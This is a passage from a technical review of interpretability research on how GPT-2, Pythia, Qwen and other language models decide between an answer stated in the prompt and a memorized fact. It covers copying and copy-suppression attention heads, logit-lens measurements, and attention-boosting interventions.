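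The measured losses are not shares of responsibility for each position. Blocking the subject causes a drop of 60% and blocking the other tokens causes a drop of 45%. These add up to more than 100% because the prediction depends on both. The ranking also changes with the measure. Relation heads contribute more to the logit than subject heads in Pythia-2.8B, while blocking the subject does more damage in GPT-2 XL.

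Which part of the prompt is corrupted also affects which position appears important. Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject and found an important site there. Liu and colleagues added noise to the relation and found an important site at the end of the prompt, where the relation also ended. A fair comparison would corrupt the subject and the relation separately in the same prompts and use the same measure for both.

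Finally, in all of these prompts, only the subject points to a particular answer. Without "iPhone", the rest of "iPhone was developed by" doesn't indicate any particular company. A prompt that also states "Google" gives the model another possible source for its answer. The importance of the subject position in recall from memory therefore doesn't show which position determines whether the model answers "Apple" or "Google" in that case.

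## When the prompt contradicts memory: the position of the stated answer

In "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", the last position can attend to both mentions of the iPhone and to "Google". Ortu and colleagues studied how the stated answer, here "Google", competes with the memorized one, "Apple", in such prompts, mainly in GPT-2 small. They compared the two answers' scores first by token position, then by attention or MLP block, and then by attention head.

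### The prompts and the outcome

CounterFact contains almost 22,000 prompts. Ortu and colleagues aimed to keep only those that the model completes correctly from memory and whose two answers are single tokens, so that each answer has one logit. They then drew their 10,000 prompts at random.

The context answer had a higher probability than the memory answer in 96% of these prompts, and in most of them it ranked first in the whole vocabulary. (One sentence in the paper credits the memory answer with the 96%. This must be a slip, since the same paper puts GPT-2's rate of memory answers at about 4%.)

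The selection was less strict than intended. Dotsinski and colleagues found that GPT-2 small ranks the memory answer first for only 5,179 of the 10,000 original sentences. But the context answer still won 95% of the time on 6,098 prompts for which they had checked that the model could recall the fact, so the loose selection does not explain the outcome.

### Where each answer appears

Ortu and colleagues applied the logit lens at every position and layer and averaged the two answers' logits over the prompts. In the early layers, the memory answer scores highest at the subject position. The first MLP layer raises its average logit there from 0.38 to 0.74 in the prompt's first sentence, and from 0.9 to 1.93 in the second. The context answer scores highest at the attribute position.

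In the late layers, both answers score highest at the last position. The memory answer also scores highly at the end of the first relation, just before "Google". This is expected because the model has not yet processed "Google" at that point and must complete "iPhone was developed by" from memory.

The rise from 0.9 to 1.93 is modest evidence that the model retrieves the fact at the subject. A logit means little by itself, since adding the same number to every token's logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The starting values also differ between the two sentences, possibly because the second "iPhone" can attend to the first sentence while the first "iPhone" has only "Redefine:" before it.

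The subject's name can also contain the memory answer. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies*, found that this is true of 62.3% of the GPT-2 prompts. For example, the subject "Microsoft Office 2007" contains the answer "Microsoft". A high score for "Microsoft" at that subject may reflect the word itself rather than a recalled fact.

The context answer's high early score at the attribute position may likewise reflect only the identity of the token "Google". In an appendix to Ortu and colleagues' paper, the context answer ranks among the top 20 tokens there in the first five layers but falls to between 20th and 70th place in the later ones, which suggests that this effect fades. By then, the vector at "Google" presumably serves more to predict the next token, a full stop. The token's identity may still be available to other positions, since the lens can miss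 information that is present.

At the last position, the logits of both answers rise from below 1 in the early layers to around 15 in the final one. They begin to separate clearly after the fifth layer, and the context answer's lead then grows. These averages do not show which layers or heads bring "Google" to the last position.

### Attention blocks and MLPs

To find which parts of the network produce the lead, Ortu and colleagues calculated a context-minus-memory margin for each attention block and MLP at the last position. As in the projection of a single head, the margin is the amount the component adds to the logit of "Google" minus the amount it adds to the logit of "Apple". A positive margin means the component pushes the prediction towards the context answer.

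Blocks in layers 0 to 4 have margins close to zero. In later layers, attention blocks almost always have larger margins than MLPs. Dotsinski and colleagues, whose results closely match the original ones, report attention peaks of about 1.3 in layers 7 and 9 and a highest MLP margin of about 0.7. If we treat these margins as additions to the final logits, an attention block with a margin of 1.3 multiplies the odds of "Google" over "Apple" by about 3.7, and an MLP with a margin of 0.7 doubles them.

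These figures cover only what each block adds directly at the last position. MLPs enrich the subject's vector at an earlier position, and attention carries their contribution to the last position, where it counts towards the attention block's margin. The comparison is therefore compatible with the view that MLPs retrieve much of the model's stored information about the subject.

The attention block in the last layer has a margin of about −0.8, so it favours the memory answer. Ortu and colleagues first suggested that factual information might reach the last position only in the final layers, but they arrived at a different explanation from the results for individual heads.

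### The heads with the largest margins

Ortu and colleagues calculated the same margin for the output of each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads at the last position. A few heads account for much of the difference between the two answers.

| Heads | Answer favoured | Share of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| L7H2 and L7H10 | Context | 75% of layer 7's positive margin |
| L9H6 and L9H9 | Context | 65% of layer 9's margin |
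| L10H0 and L10H10 | Context | No share given |
| L10H7 | Memory | 33% of all negative contributions in the network |
| L11H10 | Memory | 37% of all negative contributions in the network |

L11H10 accounts for much of the negative margin in the last attention block. In layer 10, L10H7 pushes the margin in the opposite direction from L10H0 and L10H10, so their effects partly cancel in the layer's total.

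The memory-favouring heads L10H7 and L11H10 together supply about 70% of the push against the context answer, but this push is usually too weak to change the outcome. The model gave the memory answer on only 4.13% of prompts, and this fell to 0.65% when Ortu and colleagues removed both heads. The two heads therefore matter for most of the prompts where the memory answer wins.

Campregher and colleagues obtained almost the same result with a narrower deletion. They zeroed only the two heads' attention weights from the last position to the attribute position, and memory answers fell from 412 to 65 in 10,000 prompts. In these prompts, nearly all of the two heads' support for the memory answer seems to depend on their attention to the answer stated in the context.

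### Both groups of heads read "Google"

Ortu and colleagues found that L10H7 and L11H10, two heads that favour the factual answer "Apple", attend mainly from the last position to the attribute position, where "Google" appears, rather than to "iPhone". Their attention patterns closely resemble those of the heads that favour the context answer, which attend to "Google" to copy it into the prediction.

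This is possible because heads have different value and output matrices, so two of them can put the same weight on "Google" and push its logit in opposite directions. L10H7 lowers the logit of the context answer, "Google", by 1.13 and L11H10 lowers it by 1.05, the largest reductions by any heads in the network. Their logits for the memory answer, "Apple", are below the average for their layers, so they favor "Apple" only by lowering "Google". Other researchers call this effect copy suppression.

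Attention heads that read from the attribute position supply most of the support for the context answer and also most of its suppression. Ortu and colleagues conclude that this suppression contributes the most to memory answers, more than the heads that promote the remembered fact from the subject position.

That conclusion concerns the difference between the two answers' logits. A head that responds to the relation "was developed by" and raises the logits of all companies equally has a margin of zero, even if it makes a company much more likely to be the next word. L10H7 and L11H10 mostly lower the logit of "Google", so they cannot explain why the logit of the memory answer, "Apple", rises to around 15. Some other part of the network must raise "Apple" enough for it to win when "Google" is suppressed. The information needed to do this may still come from the subject, even if no single head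 that reads the subject has a large margin.

### Patching and blocking the stated answer

Apart from the deletions, these findings rest on the logit lens and attention weights. Knockout experiments in *From RAGs to rich parameters* (2024) also point to the position of the stated answer in two other models, Llama 2 and Phi-2. The prompts contained retrieved text that included the answer. Blocking the last position from reading the stated answer reduced the answer's probability by up to 20% in Llama 2 and 25% in Phi-2, while blocking it from reading the subject in the question reduced it by only 5%. The retrieved text may also name the subject, so this small drop does not show that the model ignores the subject.

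Jumle (2026) tested the route more directly in *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory*. The main study is about whether a model can store what a user has said as a vector and use it in a later conversation. An appendix covers how models read such facts when they are still in the prompt. Each prompt contains a fact and a question about it, such as "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?" Jumle supplied the beginning of the reply, "Your dog's name is", and measured the logits for the next token.

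A second version of the prompt replaced "Pepper" with "Rocky" and kept every other token the same. Jumle copied internal vectors from the Pepper run into the Rocky run at one position, in either one layer or five neighbouring layers. Jumle then measured how far this patch shifted the difference between the two names' logits towards its value in the Pepper run, where 0 means no effect and 1 means the model favoured "Pepper" as strongly as it did in that run. In a separate experiment, Jumle blocked attention from the last position to each of the two positions, five layers at a time.

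| Test | Position | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patching, highest share recovered | "dog" in the question | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Patching, highest share recovered | "Pepper" | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blocking attention, largest loss | "dog" in the question | None | Not tested |
| Blocking attention, largest loss | "Pepper" | 0.59 | Not tested |

The blocking experiment was possible only in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Many layers of Qwen3.5-2B merge all past tokens into a single running state, so those layers have no separate connection to remove.

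The zero for "dog" is informative because Jumle patched the second mention, which comes after "Pepper" and could have picked up the name. Patching the first, which comes before the name, could not have changed anything. Patching "dog" in the reply, "Your dog's name is", recovered at most 0.03. The subject position therefore holds no usable copy of the stated answer, although Jumle notes that it may hold a pointer to where the answer is.

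For "Pepper", full recovery in the first layers is almost guaranteed, since that token is the only difference between the prompts. But in Qwen3.5-2B, recovery stays complete until a sharp drop at block 19 of 24, and in Qwen2.5-1.5B it falls only in the last blocks. The information that decides between the two names therefore stays at the position of the stated answer through most of the network's layers.

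Blocking attention gave a less clear-cut result. Preventing the last position from attending to "Pepper" in the last window, layers 23 to 27, removed 0.59 of the preference that the stated fact had produced (95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.81). Blocking attention in any earlier window did not reduce the preference.

Both results come from only seven facts. Unlike with the iPhone prompts, the model has no memorized answer for the subject, because it learned nothing about this user's dog in training. The experiment therefore traces how a model processes a stated answer, but it can't show how much the subject matters when the stated answer contradicts a memorized one.

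### How relay tokens fit in

Patching the vector at "Pepper" can recover everything, but blocking attention from the final "is" to "Pepper" has an effect of only 0.59. Jumle attributes the rest to relay tokens, which lie between the stated answer and the end of the prompt and can read the answer and pass it on. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) describes the same two-step route in models that process both images and text. Blocking attention closes only the direct route from "Pepper" to "is", while patching changes what travels along both the direct and the relayed route.

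Blocking the earlier windows probably caused no drop because the last position could still read "Pepper" in later layers. Some of the remaining 0.41 could also come from direct reading before layer 23. Jumle inferred the relay route from these five-layer windows and did not test it separately. Blocking the direct connection in all layers at once would show how much the relays can supply alone.

The patching results also suggest that relay tokens probably either copy the name late or help without carrying it. A patch at "Pepper" in a late layer does not change what attention has already copied to other positions, so any copies of "Rocky" there remain. If the prediction depended heavily on copies made in early layers, the patch would recover only part of the flip, but recovery stays complete until late in the network.

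*Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that they help without carrying it. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B prompts that state a well-known person's name and then ask for it, using 100 names and five prompt templates. They cut connections by setting attention weights to zero after the softmax.

When He and colleagues stopped the last position from reading the name but let the tokens in between read it, the model almost always gave a wrong name or no name. The tokens in between had generally not stored a copy that the last position could use. This does not necessarily contradict Jumle's remaining 0.41. He and colleagues counted completed answers while Jumle measured logits, and a model's logits can still partly favor a name when it produces another word.

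He and colleagues then did the reverse, letting the last position read the name but blocking the other tokens from doing so. Almost half the time, the model gave a different name for the right person, such as "George" for "Orwell". With two of the five templates, it often failed altogether. One of these listed the name among ordinary nouns and asked which was a person's name, and the model answered "Mouse" instead of "Nobel".

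In those two templates, the last position's attention to the name had dropped sharply in the late layers. When He and colleagues restored the original attention weights, almost all the answers again referred to the right person. The intermediate tokens therefore mattered mainly because they directed the last position's attention to the name. Letting them attend to the name in only layers 5 and 6 was enough to improve the answers substantially in both templates.

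The copying happens later. Blocking attention to the name eight layers at a time caused few failures in the first half of the 36-layer model and many in the second half. This agrees with Jumle's finding that the stated answer stays at its own position until late in the network.

Some intermediate tokens can store the name. When He and colleagues added "a physicist" after "Einstein" and blocked the last position from reading the name, the model recovered the right name more often than without the description, although most answers were still wrong. An incorrect profession did not help, and "a human" helped very little. A description therefore seems to store the name only if it is true of the person and closely associated with them.

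## Attention heads that copy the stated answer and heads that suppress it

In the iPhone prompt, several heads attend to "Google" and raise its score, while L10H7 and L11H10 attend to the same token and lower its score. Two mechanisms account for much of this. Induction continues a pattern from earlier in the prompt, and copy suppression lowers the score of a token that the model is about to repeat. Researchers broadly agree on how both work but disagree on whether the suppressing heads respond the same way to true and false statements.

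### How induction copies "Google"

If "A B" has occurred in a prompt and "A" comes up again, an induction head raises the score of "B". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* described the mechanism in 2021 in small models without MLPs. It requires two heads in different layers. In the iPhone prompt, the steps are:

1. In an early layer, a head at "Google" attends to the token just before it and adds information about that token to the vector. The vector at "Google" now encodes the fact that "by" came before it.
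2. In a later layer, the induction head at the final "by" computes a query that matches positions preceded by "by". The key at "Google" fits, so "Google" receives a large attention weight.
3. The head's value and output matrices convert the vector at "Google" into a higher logit for "Google".

The head therefore attends to the token after the earlier "was developed by". None of the steps requires knowledge of phones or companies, and induction heads also continue repeated sequences of random tokens.

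Ortu and colleagues attribute the context answer to induction heads. Their prompts repeat a sentence almost word for word, which is nearly ideal for induction, and the heads they found do attend to "Google" and raise its logit. But this doesn't show how each head finds "Google". Two of the heads, L9H6 and L9H9, are also among the name movers that copy "Mary" in the John and Mary sentence. Simple induction would fail there because the earlier "to" is followed by "the office", not a name. These two heads can evidently locate a token in other ways, so "copying heads" is a safer name for the group.

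### How L10H7 suppresses a copy

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Copy Suppression*, first released in 2023, set out to explain everything L10H7 does in GPT-2 small on ordinary web text, rather than on one type of prompt. They found that its main role has three steps:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the prompt. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
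2. L10H7 attends from the last position back to the earlier "love".
3. Its output lowers the logit of "love", which makes "war" more likely.

The model's prediction determines where L10H7 attends. By layer 10, the vector at the last position contains a component that represents "love" as the next token. The head turns this component into a query that matches the key at the earlier "love".

The layers of the copying heads fit this account of the iPhone prompt. L7H2, L7H10, L9H6 and L9H9 come before L10H7 and can supply the early prediction of "Google". L10H0 and L10H10 are in the same layer as L10H7, so L11H10 is the only one of the two suppressing heads that can respond to their output.

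### Measurements of L10H7

McDougall and colleagues first examined the head's weights without running any text through the model. They calculated two matrices, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

$$W_U\,W_{OV}\,\text{MLP}_0(W_E) \qquad\text{and}\qquad W_U\,W_{QK}\,\text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

$W_E$ is the embedding matrix, and $\text{MLP}_0$ is the first MLP, which GPT-2 small uses to represent a token's identity. $W_{OV}$ combines the head's value and output matrices, and $W_{QK}$ combines its query and key matrices. A column of the first matrix shows how much the head adds to every token's logit when it attends to a given token. A row of the second shows the attention scores of all possible earlier tokens when the model is predicting a given token. Copy suppression should produce strongly negative values on the diagonal of the first matrix and the highest values on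 the diagonal of the second.

| Test of L10H7 | Result |
|---|---|
| Tokens whose own logit is among the ten that the head lowers most when it reads them (weights only) | 84.7% |
| Predicted tokens for which the highest attention score goes to the same token (weights only) | 95.7% |
| Strongly attended tokens whose own logit is among the ten that the head lowers most (web text) | 78.2% |
| Share of the head's effect that remains when only copy suppression is left | 76.9% |

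GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens, so the second result could simply mean that the head matches similar vectors. McDougall and colleagues therefore replaced the prediction on the query side with the token's own embedding. The match became much weaker, which suggests that L10H7 responds to the token the model is predicting rather than the one it has just read.

For the last result, they removed everything L10H7 does except copy suppression. At each position they kept only its reading of the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from each of these they kept only the part that lowers the token's own logit. They replaced the rest with average values. They then compared the model's predictions with the originals using KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical:

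$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{copy suppression only}}}{D_{\text{head's direct effect removed}}}$$

The 76.9% is impressive for a head studied across general text. However, the same procedure preserved more than half the effect of many other late heads, including heads that do not mainly suppress tokens, so a score of 50% would mean little. The figure also fell to 45% when McDougall and colleagues used the absolute change in the model's loss as the measure instead.

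The head also suppresses other forms of the word it reads. When it reads "prisons", it can suppress "prison" most, and when it reads "Wrap", it can suppress "wrapping". The main exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the", which it suppresses least.

McDougall and colleagues don't know why training produces suppressing heads. These heads might prevent overconfident predictions, since L10H7 makes the model's output less certain on average. They might also correct earlier heads that copy too much because a word that has appeared once in a text is usually more likely to appear again. Or they might counteract a tendency to repeat the current token that comes from sharing one matrix between embedding and unembedding, but this can't explain the suppressing heads in models that use separate matrices.

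### Why removing one head can mislead

Copy suppression depends on copying, which complicates experiments that remove heads. McDougall and colleagues demonstrated this with the John and Mary sentences. When the name movers predict the correct name, L10H7 and L11H10 attend more strongly to that name and lower its score, though not enough to change the answer. If researchers remove the name movers, the two heads have less of a prediction to suppress and lower the score less. This weaker suppression made up 39% of the compensation by later components. An experiment that deletes a copying head can therefore underestimate how much that head normally contributes.

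The two suppressing heads can also substitute for each other. Once L10H7 has lowered a token's score, L11H10 attends less to that token, so removing L10H7 makes L11H10 suppress the token more. In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, a blog post that accompanies the paper, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing describe L11H10 as a weaker copy suppressor.

Ortu and colleagues avoided this second problem by removing both heads at once. Memory answers fell sharply, which shows that the pair matters but not how the heads contribute to those answers.

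### Three explanations of the memory-favouring heads

The heads might retrieve facts, suppress statements that the model's memory contradicts, or suppress copying in general. Each explanation predicts different results in at least one of the following tests.

| Test | Fact retrieval | Suppression of false statements | General copy suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove both heads | Fewer memory answers | Fewer memory answers | Fewer memory answers |
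| Measure the logit they give a false stated answer | Little change | Strongly lowered | Strongly lowered |
| Repeat a sequence of random tokens | No effect | No effect | Repeated token lowered |
| State the true answer and boost the heads | No fewer correct answers | Little change | Fewer correct answers |

The evidence fits poorly with the idea that these heads retrieve stored facts. Both heads lower the logit of "Google" more than any other heads do, and they give "Apple" a below-average logit. If they retrieved facts from "iPhone", they should keep working without access to "Google", but in Campregher and colleagues' deletion test they lost nearly all of their support for the memory answer. Campregher and colleagues also found that boosting these heads produces the memory answer far more often when the subject's name already contains it, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". This suggests that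 the heads mainly suppress the stated answer, while other parts of the network supply the memory answer.

The random-token test favours general copy suppression over a response to falsehood, because a random sequence states nothing that could be true or false. Earlier researchers had found "anti-induction" heads, which lower the score of the token that would continue a repeated sequence. McDougall and colleagues suspected that these heads were suppressing the predictions of induction heads. They scored heads from several families of models on repeated random tokens and on the John and Mary sentences. Among heads that suppressed tokens in both tasks, including L10H7, the two scores were strongly correlated.

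In the John and Mary sentences, L10H7 suppresses the correct answer at its ordinary strength. On web text, it helps on average but makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better. A head that singled out false statements should do better. The web-text result is weak evidence, however, because most of GPT-2's late heads are harmful on more than a quarter of completions.

### Boosting the heads when the stated answer is true

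Campregher and colleagues tested the two kinds of suppression directly. They replaced the false answer in each prompt with the true one, as in "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by", so that copying and memory both promote "Apple". They then increased the attention from the last position to the stated answer in L10H7 and L11H10, and in the three corresponding heads of Pythia-6.9B.

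The share of correct answers fell steadily as the factor increased. In GPT-2 small, it was below 90% at a factor of 5. At a factor of 10, it was below 70% in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B, and most of Pythia-6.9B's wrong answers were "the" or "also". Campregher and colleagues concluded that the heads suppress copying in general.

Alternatively, such large factors may simply damage the model. As a control, Campregher and colleagues boosted randomly chosen heads from the same layers of GPT-2 small, and the model mostly kept giving the stated answer at factors up to 10. However, they ran this control only on prompts with false statements. The control is also weak because a random head may pay almost no attention to the stated answer, so its attention weight would still be small after being multiplied by ten. A better control would be to boost a head that attends strongly to "Apple" but does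 not lower the score of "Apple".

The falls are also smaller than those for false answers. A factor of 5 makes GPT-2 small abandon a false stated answer in about half of the prompts, but a true one in only slightly more than a tenth. This could look like a preference for true statements, but general suppression predicts the same difference. Suppose that boosting lowers the stated answer by 4 logits. If "Google" leads "Apple" by 3, "Apple" now wins by 1. If the prompt states "Apple", memory supports it as well, and it might lead the next candidate by 6. After the same reduction, it still wins by 2. (These numbers are invented.)

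### Do the heads reward true copies?

Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, confirmed that a small group of specialised heads drives the competition in GPT-2, as Dotsinski and colleagues did for both GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B. But Wiegman, Perotti and colleagues describe the memory-favouring heads differently, as "copy regulators" that penalise copying false information and reward copying true information.

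Taken literally, this contradicts Campregher and colleagues' conclusion. If L10H7 and L11H10 raised the logit of a true stated answer, multiplying their attention to it should raise that logit further. The fall in correct answers would then have to come from a side effect, such as later layers responding to an unusually large vector.

The two accounts conflict if Wiegman and colleagues' "reward" means an increase in the true answer's own logit, but they may be compatible if it means only a gain relative to other tokens. Wiegman and colleagues tracked softmax-normalised logits as well as raw ones, and a softmax makes each token's score depend on all the others. A head can lower the logit of "Apple" by 1 and still increase its probability if it lowers the main competitors by 2. Campregher and colleagues, by contrast, counted the model's final answers after boosting.

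McDougall and colleagues' findings make it unlikely that L10H7 directly raises the logit of a true stated answer. The head's weights lower the logit of most tokens it attends to, and it attends most to tokens that the model already predicts strongly. It should therefore suppress a true stated answer, which both copying and memory support, at least as much as a false one. The copy-regulator account is still possible, because the weight calculations treat each position as if it held only a token's identity. In a real prompt, the vector at "Apple" also contains information from "iPhone was developed by", which could change the head's output. Measuring the two heads' effect on the logit of "Apple" at their normal attention weights, in matched prompts that state "Apple" or "Google", would settle the question.

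### Suppressing correct answers in a list

Models also suppress true answers when a task forbids repetition. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct to list three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor. They analysed only lists with three correct answers, leaving 116 to 1,285 lists for each combination of model and topic.

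Suppose a model listing Chinese cities has already written "1. Beijing 2. Shanghai 3." Yan and Jia found that attention in the middle layers carries information about China to the last position, where the MLPs raise the logits of Beijing, Shanghai and Guangzhou. From about layer 28 of 32, attention to the earlier answers lowers the logits of Beijing and Shanghai, and the MLPs lower them further, leaving Guangzhou as the strongest candidate.

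To separate the contributions of different positions, Yan and Jia added up what all the heads in a layer read from one earlier answer, such as "Beijing", and projected the sum onto the vocabulary. They also blocked the last position from reading that answer and observed how the MLP outputs changed. Both tests showed that earlier answers trigger their own suppression, and the blocking test also showed that reading them helps the MLPs raise the scores of new answers.

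This supports general copy suppression because "Beijing" is a true answer and Yan and Jia did not boost any weights. But it is indirect evidence about L10H7, because a list requires a new answer while the iPhone prompt encourages repetition. The models may use different heads for the two tasks, or the same heads to different degrees.

Yan and Jia's results also cast doubt on a neat division between copying heads and suppressing heads in these models. Heads that often raised the score of the subject or an answer also tended to lower such scores often. Yan and Jia's criterion may exaggerate this overlap. They counted a head as promoting or suppressing a token if the logit it gave that token was more than one standard deviation above or below its layer's average, so a head with generally large outputs would often meet both conditions.

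## Changing the model's answer by rescaling a few attention weights

Attention heads L10H7 and L11H10 lower the score of "Google" when they attend to it, so increasing that attention should make the model more likely to answer "Apple". Ortu and colleagues tested this by increasing the attention weights after the softmax.

### The boosting experiment

In GPT-2 small, they increased the weight with which the last position (the final "by") attends to the attribute position ("Google") in each of the two heads. In Pythia-6.9B, they increased the same weight in three heads. They tried multiplying it by 2, 5, 10 and 100 and kept the factor that produced the most memory answers, which was 5 in both models.

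| Model | Boosted heads | Memory answers before | Memory answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | L10H7, L11H10 | 4% | 50% |
| Pythia-6.9B | L17H28, L20H18, L21H8 | 30% | 50% |

Both models reach 50%, a gain of 46 points for GPT-2 but only 20 for Pythia. The edit doesn't change the model's parameters. The model computes new attention weights for every prompt, so the boost affects only the prompts it is applied to.

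Ortu and colleagues do not mention using separate prompts to choose the scaling factor. With only four candidate factors and 10,000 prompts, choosing the factor on the same prompts could hardly have inflated the result. They searched more widely when choosing attention heads, and that search matters more for interpreting the result.

### Two of 33,264 weights

Ortu and colleagues call the result remarkable because they changed only two of GPT-2's 33,264 attention values and three of Pythia's 270,848. The GPT-2 figure is easy to reconstruct. The model has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads. In a prompt of 21 tokens, each token can attend to itself and to every earlier token, which gives 21 × 22 / 2 = 231 pairs per head, and 144 × 231 = 33,264. (A prompt of 22 tokens gives the same number if one leaves out each token's attention to itself.)

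The Pythia figure of 270,848 cannot be an exact count, because dividing it by Pythia-6.9B's 32 × 32 = 1,024 heads gives 264.5 attention weights per head. It may come from halving the full 23 × 23 attention grid of a 23-token prompt. The exact count for such a prompt would be 276 per head, or 282,624 in total. The difference is about 4% and does not affect the argument.

The choice of denominator has a larger effect. The number of attention weights grows roughly with the square of the prompt's length. A 42-token prompt would have 130,032 of them in GPT-2 small, so the same edit would involve about a quarter as large a share of the weights without being any more precise. Only 3,024 of the 33,264 weights belong to the last position, and only 144 of those, one per head, connect it to "Google". Ortu and colleagues therefore boosted two of the 144 weights that can carry "Google" directly to the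 prediction, or 1.4%. In Pythia, they boosted three of 1,024, or 0.3%. These shares are still small, but they are far larger than the 0.006% and 0.001% that the headline figures imply.

Editing only a small fraction of the weights also doesn't show that the others are unimportant. Ortu and colleagues measured how much each of the 144 heads favoured either answer, then picked the two that most favoured the answer from memory. Such a search will tend to find any connections that strongly affect the outcome, even if the model also depends on many others.

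Boosting also exaggerates the effect the two weights have at their ordinary strength. Multiplying them by 5 raises the share of memory answers by 46 percentage points, whereas deleting both connections, as Campregher and colleagues did, lowers it by only about 3.5 points.

Because the boosted heads mainly push "Google" down, the edit relies on other connections to make "Apple" the next candidate. To show that those connections don't matter, one would have to delete them and find that the boosted model still answers "Apple".

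### Other factors and other heads

Campregher and colleagues repeated the experiment and counted GPT-2's memory answers at six factors, including zero (deletion) and one (no change).

| Factor | Memory answers in 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65 |
| 1 | 412 |
| 2 | 1,377 |
| 5 | 5,032 |
| 10 | 5,274 |
| 100 | 70 |

A factor of 10 worked best in their run, though they do not consider its advantage over 5 critical. The curve rises steeply up to 5 and is almost flat after that. A rough calculation may explain this. At ordinary strength, the two heads together lower the context answer's logit by about 2.2. If nearly all of this comes from the attribute position, a factor of 5 adds four times that reduction, or about 8.7 logits, which should be enough to overturn most leads that can be overturned at all. The real reduction is probably smaller, because once L10H7 has lowered a token's score,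 L11H10 attends to that token less, and the factor multiplies a smaller weight.

Beyond that point, increasing the factor mostly makes the model produce words that are neither answer. At a factor of 10, GPT-2 gave neither answer in 45% of the 3,771 prompts whose subject does not contain the memory answer. Those cases alone make up 17% of the whole set, so we can't assume that GPT-2 answers "Apple" whenever it stops answering "Google".

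At a factor of 100, the model almost never gives the memory answer. The count is close to the one for deletion, but here it is low because the model mostly produces words that are neither answer. Campregher and colleagues attribute this to instability. In a boosted head, the vector read from "Google" becomes a hundred times its normal size and can dominate the residual stream. The final normalisation then shrinks everything else, including the information that favours "Apple".

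Smaller boosts do not seem to work by disrupting the model like this. As a control, Campregher and colleagues boosted randomly chosen heads, using four random seeds. Up to a factor of 10, the model still mostly gave the context answer, so the switch to memory answers depends on the choice of heads. Above 10, the model sometimes gave neither answer.

The control tells us less about how unusual L10H7 and L11H10 are. Their two layers contain 22 other heads, and four seeds sample few of the possible combinations. Some of those heads, such as L10H0 and L10H10, copy "Google". Boosting them can only strengthen an answer that already wins 96% of the time, so it would appear to have no effect. A full comparison would boost the connection to "Google" in each of the 144 heads in turn and record the logit difference rather than the answer. Campregher and colleagues report the random-head test only for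 GPT-2, so the three Pythia heads have no such control.

### Boosting and damping several heads together

Wiegman and colleagues combined interventions in GPT-2 and found that boosting several memory-favouring heads at once can improve factual accuracy more than the separate gains would suggest. Damping the copying heads as well increased the gain further.

Boosting two heads together can produce more correct answers than the separate boosts combined, even if the heads do not influence each other. Suppose that "Google" leads "Apple" by 3 logits and that boosting either head reduces the lead by 2. Neither boost changes the answer alone, but together they reduce the lead by 4, and "Apple" wins by 1. The effects on the logits are additive, but the number of memory answers rises from zero to one. Damping a copying head helps in the same way, by reducing the initial lead. Testing whether the heads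 amplify each other's effects would require comparing the logits.

### Interventions on whole heads and on the residual stream

Ortu and colleagues' edit is unusually narrow because it specifies both the position that reads and the position it reads from. Other researchers have controlled the same choice with broader interventions. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) scaled the value vectors of a single head. Jin and others (2024) removed several heads with a method called PH3. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) reran PH3 and developed an alternative. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) added a vector to the residual stream at chosen token positions in *To Copy or Not to Copy*. Their paper also summarises work by Minder and others (2025), who controlled the choice through a single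 direction in one layer.

| Work | What changes | Positions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Ortu and colleagues | One attention weight in each of two or three heads | The last position's reading of the attribute position |
| Yu and colleagues | All value vectors of one head | Apparently every position |
| Jin and others | Selected heads, removed | Everything the heads read, from any position |
| Li and colleagues | Outputs of selected heads, removed or rescaled | Everything the heads read, from any position |
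| Minder and others | One direction in one layer | A layer rather than a named token position, in Farahani and colleagues' summary |
| Farahani and colleagues | A vector added in one layer | The attribute, subject or last position, tested separately |

The entry for Yu and colleagues is an inference. As Campregher and colleagues point out, Yu and colleagues do not specify which positions they scaled, but their results differ from those of Ortu and colleagues in a way that suggests they scaled all positions. Multiplying every value vector by $\alpha$ multiplies the head's whole output by $\alpha$, whether the head attends to the subject, the relation or the stated answer.

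Minder and others first fine-tuned models on a task that made them choose between the context and their prior knowledge. They then found a one-dimensional subspace that works like a continuous knob for this choice. In general, one can set such a knob by changing a vector's component along a fixed direction $u$ of length 1 to a chosen value $c$:

$$x \leftarrow x + (c - u \cdot x)\,u$$

Everything at right angles to $u$ stays the same. A single number can thus control the choice, but that number summarises what the earlier layers computed from all the tokens, so the information need not come from one token position. Farahani and colleagues note that their method, unlike this one, needs no fine-tuning.

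### Scaling one head towards context and towards memory

Yu and colleagues worked mainly with Pythia-1.4B. Their prompts asserted a false capital, as in "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for that country's capital in a question-and-answer format. They combined 248 countries with false capitals to make 62,992 prompts. The unmodified model gave the context answer for 26% of the prompts and the memory answer for 43%.

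To find heads to scale, Yu and colleagues projected each head's output onto the memory and context answers in 200 prompts, half with each outcome. They tested the promising heads on the same prompts and kept the most effective one for each answer. Multiplying the value vectors of the "memory head", L15H7, by −0.7 had the strongest effect. On the full set, this raised context answers to 86.2% and reduced memory answers to 4%. Their abstract gives the first figure as 88%.

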